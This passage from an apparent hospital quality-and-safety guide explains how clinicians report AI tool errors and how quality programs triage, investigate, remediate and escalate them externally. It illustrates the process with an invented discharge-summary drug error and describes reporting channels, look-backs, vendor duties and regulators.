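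There is still a case for reporting every error, because one doctor cannot tell which small errors form a pattern. In the earlier example, forty doctors each corrected a missing "no", and each had good reason to think it trivial. But a quality program that receives a hundred reports a day may take a week to reach the one about a patient in danger, and staff who get no reply will stop reporting.

The rule suggested earlier for draft notes also works for other outputs. If the responsible clinician corrects an error before anyone uses the output, a line in a shared log is enough. An error that gets past that clinician needs a full report, even if a pharmacist or the patient catches it later. A misspelling that nobody could misread does not need to be logged or reported.

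A log entry can be just the date, the tool and the type of error. Someone in the quality program counts the entries each week, and when similar ones reach an agreed number, perhaps five in a month, they are all covered in a single report. Even if just a quarter of the forty doctors had made an entry, the log would have held ten by the end of the month, and the hospital would have noticed the pattern. The log also needs a box to mark errors that could have killed or disabled someone, so that those entries reach the quality staff the same day.

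Sebin and Karaman Sebin also propose that hospitals review serious events as they happen and the rest in periodic batches. A hospital would escalate an event if it is grave or recurrent, if the event rate exceeds a limit the hospital has set, or if a safety concern remains unresolved. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the scheme in advance of use.

A fall in log entries is as ambiguous as a fall in overrides, so the log cannot replace a random audit.

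### Choosing a channel

A clinician who notices a problem usually has at least four ways to raise it.

| Channel | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button in the tool | A quick signal, perhaps with the output, time and version attached | What happened to the patient; the signal may go only to the vendor |
| IT ticket | The technical fault, and the attention of someone who can fix it | The effect on patients, especially once the software works again |
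| Safety report | The patient, the sequence of events and the harm | Technical details, unless the form has space for them |
| A word with a colleague | An immediate warning, including doubts that nobody would put in writing | Any record that others could count or search |

Suppose a sepsis tool stops receiving laboratory results. A nurse opens an IT ticket, and three hours later a technician restores the connection and closes the ticket. Nobody checks on the patients who should have had an alert during those three hours. A safety report would have given the quality program a reason to look for them, but if the nurse had filed only that report, the tool might have stayed broken while the report waited for review. The nurse should use both channels and include the ticket number in the report.

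Pressing the thumbs-down button can also help, since the vendor may then keep an output it would otherwise delete. Before relying on the button, a hospital should ask the vendor who reads the feedback, how long the company keeps it and whether the hospital can have copies.

MedStar's safety reporting system lets staff indicate an AI concern, and Duke Health is adding a flag for AI involvement to its own, along with a separate inbox for problems that do not affect safety. These options are useful only when the person reporting already suspects the software. According to Healthcare Innovation, Ratwani called MedStar's version "a weak solution" because staff may blame an AI problem on something else.

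### The fields that make a report usable

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a list of fields for AI incident reports. The list is long for someone writing at the end of a night shift, and it includes some information a clinician cannot get. The last column below, which is not part of their proposal, shows one way to divide the work.

| Field | What to record | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | The name on the screen, and the exact time if no version is visible | Reporter, then the vendor |
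| Intended use | What the tool is for, and whether this use fits | Quality program |
| Setting | The unit, the shift and how busy it was | Reporter |
| Input | The data the tool had, including anything missing or wrong | Reporter, then IT staff |
| Output and stated confidence | The exact words, mark or score, ideally as a screenshot | Reporter |
| User response | Whether the clinician accepted, changed, rejected or never saw the output, and why | Reporter |
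| Later action | The tests, orders or treatment that followed | Reporter |
| Severity | The harm that occurred and the harm that could have | Reporter, then the quality program |
| Patient group | Age, language, illness or other features that might affect the tool | Reporter, then the quality program |
| Corrective action and recurrence | What staff have done, and whether it has happened before | Quality program |
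| Exposure | How often the hospital used the tool in the same period | Quality program |

Exposure, the number of times the hospital used the tool, matters because a count of reports means little by itself. Three reports represent 1.5% of 200 uses but only 0.015% of 20,000. Either percentage covers only the errors that someone reported.

The narrative matters as much as the form's boxes. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority tells staff who report to the state's system to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description, along with the name of the software or device. Without those words, an analyst searching thousands of reports may miss the ones about AI. A nurse who isn't sure whether a product uses AI can name it and write "possible AI." Staff should also describe the full context, the contributing factors and the outcome.

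In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) published a standard form for incidents and near misses involving language models, for hospitals to adapt. They note that chat programs often hide which version of the model is running, and that answers can get worse in a long conversation. A report about a chatbot should therefore also include the whole conversation and the time of each answer. If it contains only the final wrong answer, an investigator cannot tell whether the question was unclear or the model failed to use earlier details.

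### One event, two reports

This event and the product in it, DischargeWriter, are invented. The event adapts a hypothetical case from Moëll and Sand Aronsson in which a language model lists a discontinued drug as continued in a discharge summary. A discharge summary tells a patient's other doctors what happened in the hospital. Here, the drug is spironolactone, which treats heart failure but can raise potassium to dangerous levels.

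The poor report reads:

> The discharge summary listed the wrong medication. The patient came back to the hospital. The resident did not check the summary properly. I have reminded her to be more careful.

A ward pharmacist could have written this one instead:

> An AI-drafted discharge summary told an 81-year-old man's family doctor to continue spironolactone, which the ward had stopped, and he returned with high potassium. He has chronic kidney disease and was taking nine drugs. On February 27, a doctor stopped the spironolactone because his potassium was 5.8. The drug chart shows it as stopped, and the doctor's note reads "Hold spironolactone, do not restart before kidney review." The draft came from DischargeWriter, opened from the patient's record on the general medical ward on March 3 at 4:42 p.m. No version number was visible. The draft said "Continue spironolactone 25 mg daily," with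 no confidence score or warning (screenshot attached). The resident, who had five patients to discharge that afternoon, changed the follow-up date and signed at 4:47 p.m. She says she thought the tool copied its drug list from the drug chart. The family doctor renewed the drug on March 6. On March 12, the patient came to the emergency department with a potassium of 6.4, stayed overnight for treatment, and recovered. The harm was temporary but needed hospital treatment, and it could have been fatal. We have corrected the summary, called the patient and his family doctor, and asked the vendor to keep the draft and its log. We don't know whether the tool reads the drug chart. A nurse remembers a similar error last week but not the patient's name.

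With the poor report, the quality program can do little except remind the resident again. A search for "AI" would not find the report, and an investigator would assume the resident had typed the wrong drug herself.

The good report suggests a cause that an investigator can test. In hospital notes, "hold" means to stop a drug for now, and the software may have handled that word wrongly. The investigator can search for other patients whose notes contain "hold," then compare their summaries with their drug charts. This search is urgent because some of these patients may be at home taking a drug they should have stopped. The vendor can use the exact time in the report to identify the software version, and the investigator can start with the week in which the nurse remembers a similar error.

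The resident's explanation also matters because, if the tool does not use the drug chart, other residents may share her mistaken belief. A label on the screen might then help more than a warning to be careful. The pharmacist recorded what the resident thought without judging whether her trust was warranted. The pharmacist also did not claim the AI caused the harm, because the family doctor's renewal and the lack of an earlier blood test may have contributed.

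A report this complete could take 20 minutes. The pharmacist should file the first two entries immediately so that the quality program can start protecting other patients, and add the rest later.

### Why clinicians stay silent

Some clinicians never report an AI problem because they do not know that AI was involved. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority adds that staff may not see how a tool's design contributed to an event, or may follow a recommendation that nobody recognizes as wrong until much later. Hospitals can help by labeling AI outputs on the screen and listing each unit's AI tools in the reporting form.

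Other clinicians know about the tool but blame themselves. A doctor who signs a note containing an invented dose will probably think she should have read it, and may see nothing to report about the software. Rules that make clinicians responsible for every output encourage this view. Ratwani interprets such lapses differently. According to Healthcare Innovation, he said the simulations with AI-drafted messages, mentioned earlier, were not meant to catch physicians out. People are generally poor at watching for occasional errors, so a missed error is also evidence about how the hospital designed the work.

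A survey of 109 staff in one Romanian university's clinical network suggests that many are unprepared to report AI errors. In *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026) found that 39.4% had witnessed an AI error or near miss. Respondents rated their readiness to report (their access to reporting routes, forms and oversight) from 1 to 5. Nurses averaged 2.6, the lowest of any group, while legal and compliance staff averaged 3.6. Nurses were also the least confident that they could explain, document and report an AI error.

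People who knew more about the legal rules tended to feel more ready to report, but the link was weak. Those who had witnessed an AI error felt more ready than those who had not (an average of 3.2 versus 2.8), but they were also more inclined to change their practice to protect themselves from legal risk. Popa and colleagues relied on volunteers. They also did not count actual reports, so the survey cannot show whether people who felt ready went on to file any.

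There is less evidence about time and feedback, which the Romanian survey did not measure, but both probably matter. A doctor with 26 patients a day is unlikely to complete eleven fields for an error she has already fixed. If her last three reports brought no reply, she has little reason to write a fourth. Software that fills in the product, version and time would reduce the work, and even a short reply would show her that someone had read the report.

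### Fear of liability

Clinicians have some reason to worry about how a jury would see their disagreement with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged fictional lawsuits against a radiologist, including one over a missed brain bleed.

| What participants learned about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
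|---|---|
| AI not mentioned | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants judged it most harshly when the AI had been right. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggested that people often imagine that AI is perfect and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn it isn't.

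Some of the same researchers then tested whether it mattered when the radiologist read the scan. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% said she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only after seeing the flag, compared with 53% if she read it once before and once after. Recording a view before seeing the output may therefore protect clinicians as well as help reviewers, although it takes more time. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study cannot predict real verdicts, and that a second reading may not help when the AI misses the abnormality.

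A study of treatment decisions found a similar but weaker effect. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a hypothetical cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults gave 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. Doctors who rejected the standard advice still scored above the middle of the scale. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, ratings were similar whether the doctor accepted or rejected it.

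These experiments measured blame for the care itself. None tested whether filing an incident report makes a lawsuit more likely or harder to defend, which depends partly on the report's legal protection. The results do suggest that clinicians will be most reluctant to report rejecting a correct output, because radiologists who did so faced much more blame than those who worked without AI. Radiologists who accepted a wrong output faced slightly less blame than those who worked without AI. Hospitals may therefore receive too few reports of rejected correct outputs and underestimate how often staff trust a tool too little.

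According to Healthcare Innovation, Ratwani said that contracts with electronic health record vendors typically protect the vendors from liability and leave it with the hospital and its clinicians. He said he saw something similar happening with AI, and he wants vendors to share responsibility for the safety problems they contribute to.

### What just culture and anonymous reporting can fix

In a just culture, managers look for causes in the system before they blame anyone, as the Joint Commission advises. This can reduce the fear of punishment by an employer, but it cannot control what a jury decides or help a nurse who doesn't know that AI was involved.

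It is also hard to maintain if the hospital's rules are unrealistic. If the policy requires doctors to verify every sentence of every AI draft, but the schedule leaves them nine seconds per note, almost any doctor who reports a missed error will be admitting they broke the policy. Managers can promise not to punish honest mistakes, but doctors will reasonably doubt the promise until the policy matches the time available.

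Anonymous reporting can reveal things that staff would not report under their own names. Moëll and Sand Aronsson recommend anonymous surveys and discussions in which staff can say which language models they use, even if that use breaks the rules. They compare this to needle exchanges, which reduce harm from drug use without first requiring people to stop. If twenty junior doctors admit to checking doses on a public chatbot, the hospital can warn staff about the chatbot's errors and offer an approved alternative. However, they argue by analogy and did not test whether such surveys make care safer.

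Anonymity also makes investigation harder. Nobody can ask the reporter what was on the screen, and two reports of one event may look like two events. In a small unit, the details may identify the reporter anyway. A confidential report, in which only the quality staff know the reporter's name, avoids most of these problems if reporters trust the quality staff to keep it private. Some systems could give anonymous reporters a case number so that they can answer questions later without being identified.

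Neither arrangement should delay help for a patient. If a doctor discovers that a patient has received a wrong dose suggested by a chatbot, she has to tell the treating team immediately, and she can't do that anonymously.

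## What the quality program does with a report

Quality staff first have to protect patients who may still be in danger, then work out why the event happened. One example is the pharmacist's report about DischargeWriter, the fictional tool that generated an instruction for a family doctor to continue a drug the hospital had stopped.

### Triage

Triage means deciding how urgent a report is and who should handle it. The person doing it asks whether any patient is at risk now, whether the tool is still making the error, and how bad the next case could be. The DischargeWriter report is urgent even though the patient has recovered, because the tool is still drafting summaries and the same error with another drug could kill someone. A triage nurse who considered only the harm done might leave the report for next month's committee.

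She therefore searches that day for other patients whose notes contain the word "hold" next to a drug's name and whose summaries came from DischargeWriter. She finds 64. A pharmacist compares each summary with the drug chart and finds nine that continue a drug the ward had stopped. He calls all nine patients, and three are taking the drug. Nobody yet knows why the tool makes this error, but he could not wait for an explanation before calling.

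How much harm the next case could cause depends partly on the safeguards between the error and the patient. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, a 2025 paper on a tool that screens colon biopsies, argues that a higher error rate may be acceptable if safeguards elsewhere in the system prevent harm. Triage staff should count only safeguards that someone has tested. The MedStar simulations showed that a doctor's signature is a weak safeguard.

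Triage staff also have to consider whether AI was involved when a report doesn't mention it. Joyce and colleagues found that some health systems send every report that might involve a clinical AI tool to governance staff or to an AI specialist on the patient safety team. This works only if triage staff know which tools each unit uses, so the paper recommends a searchable inventory. For example, if a report describes late sepsis treatment and the inventory shows that the ward has a sepsis alert, triage staff can send the report to the specialist even if the nurse didn't mention the alert.

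### Duke Health's system

Duke Health, an academic health system in North Carolina, manages more than 100 algorithms, according to Healthcare Innovation. It added AI specialists to its existing event reviews instead of building a second reporting system for the algorithms.

Every AI tool at Duke has a clinical owner and a model owner, who are accountable for its deployment. When someone flags AI involvement in a safety report, an AI clinical reviewer and a central monitor from the AI governance team join the usual review and work with the two owners. The clinical reviewer records what happened, how severe it was, the root cause, the remedy and the potential for harm, even when none occurred. The owners then carry out the remedy. Staff escalate high-severity events to the leaders of AI governance as needed.

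The owners know most about the tool, but they also have a reason to defend it. At Duke, the AI reviewers therefore investigate alongside the owners and then reach their own conclusion. Joyce and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals in general keep as little overlap as possible between the people who deploy a tool and those who oversee it. A small hospital with only one person who understands the software could ask another hospital to review serious cases.

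Concerns that are not safety events, such as a confusing screen or a poor fit with a clinic's workflow, go into a separate central store, which keeps them on record but out of the safety queue. Sorting them can be difficult because a complaint about layout may describe a hazard. For example, a doctor may miss examination findings that an AI scribe has put under the patient's history.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 comments about 50,123 visits, which physicians at a large US hospital system sent through an ambient scribe's app. The researchers used software to group the comments by topic and set aside 77 that did not concern safety. Drug errors, such as wrong doses, made up 18.5% of the rest. On its first pass, the software classed 148 comments as noise even though they clearly included safety concerns. A hospital that sorts comments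 automatically should therefore have someone read a sample of those the software discards.

The number of comments also depends on which physicians choose to write. Only 55 of the 470 sent any, and one sent 151. A large group of comments about sleep medicine appears to have come mainly from one specialist, so it does not show that the scribe was worse at sleep medicine than at other specialties. Dai and colleagues warn that the other 415 physicians may still have had concerns, since they may have corrected errors without reporting them.

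The same caution applies to dashboards. Duke's dashboards show the number of issues, safety events and high-severity events by tool and location, adjusted for scale. Committees can use them to spot recurring problems. But if a department trains its staff in May to use the AI flag, its count will probably rise in June even if the tool has not changed. Joyce and colleagues describe how Duke's system works but do not report how many events it has found or whether patients are safer.

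### Deciding whether AI contributed

Most events have several causes, so investigators should ask whether AI contributed to an event, not whether it was the cause. They establish that the tool produced an output, or failed to produce one it should have, and that this could have reached the person who made the decision. Then they ask what would probably have happened without the tool.

Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026), in *After harm involving AI*, argue that investigators should reconstruct how the clinician and the tool worked together before anyone assigns responsibility. They point out that incident analysis has never required complete access to a clinician's thoughts. Likewise, investigators don't need to examine every computation inside the software, but they need enough evidence to explain how the output affected the decision.

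The quality program can often test the tool directly. In the DischargeWriter case, the hospital asks the vendor to run the version from March 3 on the patient's notes 20 times, because a language model can answer differently each time. The draft continues the spironolactone in 13 of the 20 runs. The vendor then changes "hold" to "stop" in the notes and runs them another 20 times. The draft never continues the drug in those runs, so the wording of the note clearly affected the output.

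To judge whether the resident would have made the same mistake on her own, the investigators look at 70 patients from the year before the hospital bought the tool. These patients' notes also contained "hold" next to a drug, but residents wrote the summaries themselves. One of those 70 summaries wrongly continued a drug, compared with nine of the 64 that DischargeWriter drafted. The investigators conclude that the tool probably contributed.

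When a clinician and an AI make the same error, it is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it seems. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes an experiment in which pathologists examined slides with and without AI. With AI, they missed cancer on 19 slides that the model had also missed. They had recognized the cancer on only five of those slides when working without AI, so they would probably have missed most of the others anyway. The 19 misses involved six cases, all with low confidence scores. An investigator who finds a low score should therefore check whether the clinician could see it.

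If the clinician recorded her own view first, the investigator can tell whether the AI confirmed a mistake she had already made or led her to abandon a correct answer. The tool bears more responsibility for the error in the second case. The AI can also contribute to an error when its output is correct. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, part of a published exchange about AI and medical decisions, reports that in 3.9% of cases the physician and the AI both had the right diagnosis but the physician then switched to a wrong one. The researchers suggest that unrealistic explanations from the AI may have been responsible.

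### Tracing the event through five stages

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose tracing an event through five stages: an upstream fault in the tool or its data, the AI's behavior, the human response, the care decision and the harm. At each stage, investigators look for what made the problem worse and what could have stopped it. The table applies this pathway to the DischargeWriter case.

| Stage | What happened | What could have stopped it |
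|---|---|---|
| Upstream fault | The tool took its drug list from doctors' notes instead of the drug chart | Tests before launch on patients whose drugs had changed |
| AI behavior | The draft turned "hold" into "continue" | An automatic comparison of the draft with the drug chart |
| Human response | The resident signed, thinking the list came from the chart | A label on the screen giving the source of the list |
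| Care decision | The family doctor renewed the drug | A separate list of drugs the hospital had stopped, with reasons |
| Harm | The patient's potassium rose and he spent a night in the hospital | A blood test in his first week at home |

Without the table, an investigation might stop at the resident's mistake. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) reports that root cause analysis, the usual method for investigating serious events, often stops at human error without examining what caused it. When AI is involved, investigators can also stop too soon at the AI's error. "The AI hallucinated" explains no more than "the resident didn't check," because the hospital can't learn what to change from either statement.

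The pathway also guards against investigators treating every technical failure as if it had injured someone, or assuming that a correct output is safe. Suppose a hospital lowers a tool's threshold and finds more patients who might have cancer. If the specialists cannot see them all, every patient waits longer, including those who do have cancer. Even if the tool's flags are accurate, investigators would find the delay at the care decision stage.

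Real events can skip stages, repeat them or branch, and sometimes the evidence covers only part of what happened. Jeeves, a clinical safety officer in the UK, cites a 2025 news report about a health service AI tool that generated false diagnoses for one patient, who was then wrongly invited to diabetes screening. The false diagnoses belong to the AI behavior stage, and the invitation belongs to the care decision stage. An investigator would still need to find out what information the tool had and whether anyone checked its output.

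### Classifying errors by generative AI

Quality staff need common categories to count similar events. In *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, Hose, Handley and colleagues divide errors involving generative AI (here, software that writes text, such as chatbots and scribes) into those at the input stage, when information goes into the tool, and those at the output stage. They list specific types under each. Reviewers can also rate how much each error matters clinically.

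| | Chatbot answers to patients | Ambient scribe notes |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 27 medical questions | 11 simulated visits |
| Errors found | 45 | 66 |
| Share that were omissions | 42% | 83% |
| Low clinical significance | 50% | 55% |
| Moderate | 25% | 45% |
| High | 25% | None |

The scribe averaged six errors per visit and the chatbot fewer than two per question, but only the chatbot made errors of high significance. A hospital that ranked the two tools by error count would therefore prioritize the wrong one. The tests were small, and Hose and colleagues call the system preliminary. The tests covered errors in the output, so it is less clear how well the input categories work.

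An investigator can use the classification to describe what kind of error occurred and the five stages to describe how it reached the patient. DischargeWriter's error was an output error of high significance because it could have killed the patient. *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (2026) points out that categories also affect which problems people recognize. Quality staff should therefore keep the reporter's own account beside the category and reread the accounts when many events are filed under "other."

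### Looking back for other patients

If an investigation finds a fault that could have affected other patients, the hospital has to look for those patients, a process called a look-back. To do this, the hospital needs to know when the fault began, which usually means knowing when each site received the faulty version.

In an invented example, a hospital discovers that an update has made its image reader less sensitive. The new version has marked 1,080 scans negative. Before the update, the tool had missed a finding in 0.5% of the scans it marked negative, which would be about 5 of the 1,080. If the rate is now 2%, it has missed findings in about 22.

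The quickest check is to search for scans that the tool marked negative but where the radiologist reported a finding. A sudden increase in such scans after the update would support the suspicion that the tool got worse. However, these patients have already had the right result, and the search cannot find the patients who still need help because both the tool and the radiologist got their scans wrong.

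The hospital could reread every scan to find the 22 missed findings. At four minutes a scan, this would take radiologists 72 hours, or a little over three hours per missed finding, and leave them less time for new patients. Their attention will also fade because about 98% of the old scans contain no findings, so the coordinator should mix in some scans with known findings to check that the radiologists are still looking carefully.

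A random sample of 200 scans would take about 13 hours to review. It should contain about four missed findings if the miss rate is 2% and one if it is still 0.5%. Even at the higher rate, there is a 6% chance that the sample would contain no more than one, which would make the update look harmless. Finding four would suggest a problem, but the other 18 patients still wouldn't know that the tool missed something on their scans.

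The hospital may be able to narrow the search by asking the vendor to run the old version on all 1,080 scans. Suppose the old version flags 110 of them. Radiologists can reread those in about seven hours and should find around 17 of the 22 missed findings. Both versions probably miss the other five. This assumes the vendor still has the old version and the update did not change which findings are hardest to detect.

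How many scans the hospital should reread depends on what the tool looks for. A missed lung tumor may still be treatable months later, so the hospital should reread all 1,080 scans, starting with the 110. A patient with a small fracture will usually have healed or returned to the doctor, so rereading the 110 and a random sample of the others would be enough. If the hospital cannot determine when the fault began, it should start with the most recent scans, because those patients are the most likely to benefit, and work backward until the rate of missed findings returns to normal.

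### Choosing an action

The quality program can often act before it knows the full cause. The right action depends on how serious the next error could be, who is exposed and whether staff can recognize it.

| Action | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | The error is easy to recognize and a repair is coming soon | People forget warnings and miss errors when they are busy |
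| Retrain staff | Staff use the tool for the wrong purpose or misunderstand what it shows | Training does not repair the tool |
| Change a threshold | The scores still separate sick patients from healthy ones, but the tool flags too many or too few | Fewer misses usually mean more false alarms |
| Restrict use | The errors occur mainly in one patient group, unit or task | Staff have to remember the exception unless the software enforces it |
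| Roll back | The errors began with an update and the earlier version did better | Problems that the update solved will return |
| Suspend | Serious harm is plausible and no smaller step would prevent it | Patients lose whatever benefit the tool provides |

Warnings and retraining are easy, so committees are likely to choose them too often. Training did not stop the physicians in Pakistan from following flawed advice. Retraining is better suited to misuse, such as a doctor using a note-taking tool to choose treatments. Joyce and colleagues add that a hospital may need to remove a user's access for serious misuse.

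Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. A threshold of 0.35 instead of 0.50 would have flagged the brain bleed in the earlier example, which scored 0.38. But if the lower threshold caught three more bleeds a month and raised 90 more false alarms, radiologists would have to check 30 more false alarms for every extra bleed caught. That may be worthwhile for a brain bleed, but probably not for a harmless cyst.

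Sebin and Karaman Sebin want hospitals to set limits in advance for waiting times and serious or recurring events, as well as for error rates. If waiting times grow, the hospital changes the threshold or adds staff. If an event is very serious or keeps recurring, the hospital contains and corrects the problem, and may withdraw the tool. They give no universal limits, because an acceptable error rate depends on the tool's purpose, the staff available and the alternatives.

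A temporary restriction is often a reasonable compromise between suspending a tool and waiting for proof of a fault, because the hospital can reverse it. If the hospital suspended a tool after every report, it would lose useful tools over what might have been isolated errors, and staff would stop planning around those tools. Waiting for proof would leave patients exposed during an investigation that could take weeks. In the DischargeWriter case, the hospital switches off the drug list the same day and lets the tool draft the rest of the summary. Residents copy the drugs from the chart until the vendor has repaired the fault.

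### The fallback workflow and the vendor

Turning off a tool can be dangerous if staff depend on it. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to plan a substitute workflow before they start using a tool, and Kirchhoff and colleagues include fallback workflows and criteria for withdrawal among their safeguards. The plan should name who takes over the work. If a sepsis alert is turned off, nurses might check each patient's pulse, temperature and breathing at set times. If an AI scribe is turned off, doctors would have to write their own notes and may need longer appointments.

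Staff also need to know that the tool is off. Otherwise they may take the absence of output as reassurance, as some clinicians seem to have done when Jabbour and colleagues withheld predictions. A banner on the screen is safer than an email, which the night shift may not read. A hospital can test the plan by switching the tool off for a quiet shift and seeing what goes wrong.

The vendor has evidence the hospital lacks, including logs, old versions and reports from other customers. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals and vendors to agree on a process for handling safety concerns and to investigate them together. They also want vendors to highlight any version change that might affect safety. The hospital should put these duties in the contract, along with a deadline for the vendor to reply, because it will have less bargaining power after an accident.

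A vendor may prefer to blame the user, so the hospital should choose the test cases itself and ask to see the outputs, not just a summary. Before it turns the tool back on, it should repeat the test that revealed the fault and check a random sample of new outputs, since the repair may have caused another error.

### Telling the patient and replying to the reporter

The hospital should tell an injured patient what happened, what it knows about the AI's part and what it is doing to prevent a repeat. The man who took spironolactone needs to hear that software drafted the wrong instruction and that a doctor signed it. Blaming "a computer error" would hide the hospital's own decisions about the tool, while leaving out the software would give him a false account of his care and might lead him to blame the resident alone.

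Deciding what to tell the 1,080 patients in the look-back is harder. Anyone with a missed finding needs a call from a clinician and a prompt appointment. The others might reasonably want to know that their scans had to be checked again, but a letter about a possible missed tumor may frighten a thousand people who have none. If the hospital can finish the rereading within days, it should contact the affected patients first and then tell the rest that their scans are clear. If the rereading will take months, the hospital should tell patients about it before it finishes, so that they can seek help if they have symptoms.

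Patients can also help the investigation. De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues (2025), in *From Blame to Learning*, review the 2024 edition of the London Protocol, a method for investigating health care incidents. The new edition treats patients and families as partners in the investigation because they may notice communication failures that staff miss. The man's daughter might recall that a nurse told him to stop the tablets, which would reveal another chance to catch the error. *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients* cautions that little evidence exists on the best way to involve patients.

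The London Protocol also recommends that hospitals support staff involved in an event. The resident may need to talk to someone, and she should be told that nine other summaries contained the same error.

The reporter should get an acknowledgment within a day or two and a proper answer when there is one. The pharmacist's could read:

> Thank you for reporting the DischargeWriter error. The tool takes its drug list from doctors' notes, not from the drug chart. We found the same kind of error in nine other patients' summaries and called all nine patients. We have switched off the drug list until the vendor repairs it. In June we will check 100 summaries and send you the result.

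This takes five minutes to write and shows the pharmacist that the report led to action. The hospital should send a shorter version to everyone who uses the tool.

### Conferences, peer review and the evidence

Many hospitals already hold morbidity and mortality conferences, regular meetings at which clinicians discuss deaths, complications and errors. An AI case fits this format well. As in a single-case review, the presenter can hide the outcome until everyone has written down what they would do. If half the attendees would have accepted the wrong output, it is hard to blame one doctor. The tool's clinical owner should attend, because otherwise nobody present may have the authority to make the changes the group suggests.

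In peer review, colleagues judge whether a clinician's care met professional standards, and their verdict can affect the clinician's career. It is appropriate when a doctor repeatedly signs notes without reading them, but not when the software is at fault. Reviewers need to know what the tool displayed and what the hospital had told the clinician about it, and they should not treat the AI's answer as the standard of good care. The confidentiality rules covered in the next section may also affect which process a hospital chooses.

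The evidence that any of these processes prevents harm is weak. De Micco and colleagues report that conferences and root cause analyses often become routine and produce formulaic reports that nobody acts on. *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients* notes that researchers have questioned whether root cause analysis stops events from recurring, although it remains the recommended method internationally. The evidence is even weaker for AI. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that identified 77 frameworks for governing AI in health care organizations and found that many had limited real-world use.

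The London Protocol advises investigating fewer events in more depth and making recommendations specific enough to budget for. De Micco and colleagues give an example from Tuscany, where investigators traced a cluster of prescribing errors mainly to badly designed prescribing software and poor communication when patients moved between teams. The health service redesigned the screens and standardized the handovers, and safety reportedly improved. This is encouraging, but it is a single example in a narrative review, and other changes may have contributed.

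Investigating fewer events can also work for AI errors, which tend to repeat, as long as staff group similar reports first. One thorough investigation of the "hold" error can cover the original patient and the nine others, whereas ten separate reviews might each have ended with a reminder to a different resident.

A hospital can check whether its own remedy worked without waiting for better research. Before the hospital switched off DischargeWriter's drug list, 9 of 64 summaries (14%) for patients with "hold" in their notes were wrong. If reviewers check 100 similar summaries in June and find no errors, the rule of three puts the new error rate below about 3%. They should count every mistake in the drug lists, not only the original kind, because residents who copy from the chart by hand can leave drugs out.

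## Reporting outside the hospital

A hospital's investigation protects its own patients, but other hospitals may use the same tool. If the fictional DischargeWriter mishandles the word "hold" at one hospital, it probably does so wherever the same version is used. An outside report gives someone a chance to warn those hospitals. The law may also require a report, and the deadline can pass before the investigation ends.

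### Where to send a report

Where to report a failure depends on the country and on whether the tool is a medical device, which the law regulates because its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Image readers are usually medical devices, but many scribes are not. The regulators are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the United Kingdom and the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) in Australia. Each European Union country has its own authority.

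| | The tool is a medical device | The tool is not a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer, and the FDA after a death; the state, if its law covers the event; a Patient Safety Organization (PSO) or ECRI by choice | The state, if its law covers the event; a PSO or ECRI by choice |
| United Kingdom | The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, plus the national patient safety service in England | The national patient safety service in England |
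| Australia | The TGA and the company that supplies the device | The state or territory incident system |
| European Union | The manufacturer and the national device authority | From December 2027, the national AI authority, if the tool counts as high-risk |

The hospital should always tell the vendor as well, because the vendor may be the only party that can contact all the tool's users. A nurse at the end of a shift should not have to work out the tool's legal status, so the quality program can ask the vendor for it in writing when the hospital buys the tool and record the answer in its inventory.

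People who report also want to know who will read the report and whether anyone will answer.

| Channel | Who reports | Deadline | Who can see it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting (US) | Hospitals and manufacturers, by law | Hospitals: 10 work days. Manufacturers: 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if urgent | The manufacturer and the FDA; the public sees a version without patients' names | Often questions from the manufacturer |
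| MedWatch (US) | Any clinician or patient, by choice | None | The FDA; the public sees a version without names | An acknowledgment |
| State systems (US) | Hospitals, where state law requires it | Each state sets its own | The state agency; publication rules vary | Varies |
| PSO (US) | Hospitals and clinicians that work with it, by choice | None | The PSO, under legal confidentiality | Analysis and advice |
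| ECRI (US) | Health care organizations and clinicians, by choice | None | ECRI, which keeps reports confidential | ECRI's findings |
| Yellow Card (UK) | Anyone, by choice | None | The MHRA, which may contact the manufacturer | An acknowledgment |
| Learn from Patient Safety Events (England) | National Health Service (NHS) organizations and their staff | Promptly | The organization and national safety staff | Access to the organization's own records |
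| TGA (Australia) | Suppliers and hospitals, by law; others by choice | Suppliers: 48 hours, 10 days or 30 days, depending on severity | The TGA; a public database gives brief details | An acknowledgment |
| Device vigilance (EU) | Manufacturers, by law; clinicians by choice in some countries and by law in others | Manufacturers: 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on severity | The national authority and the manufacturer | Varies |
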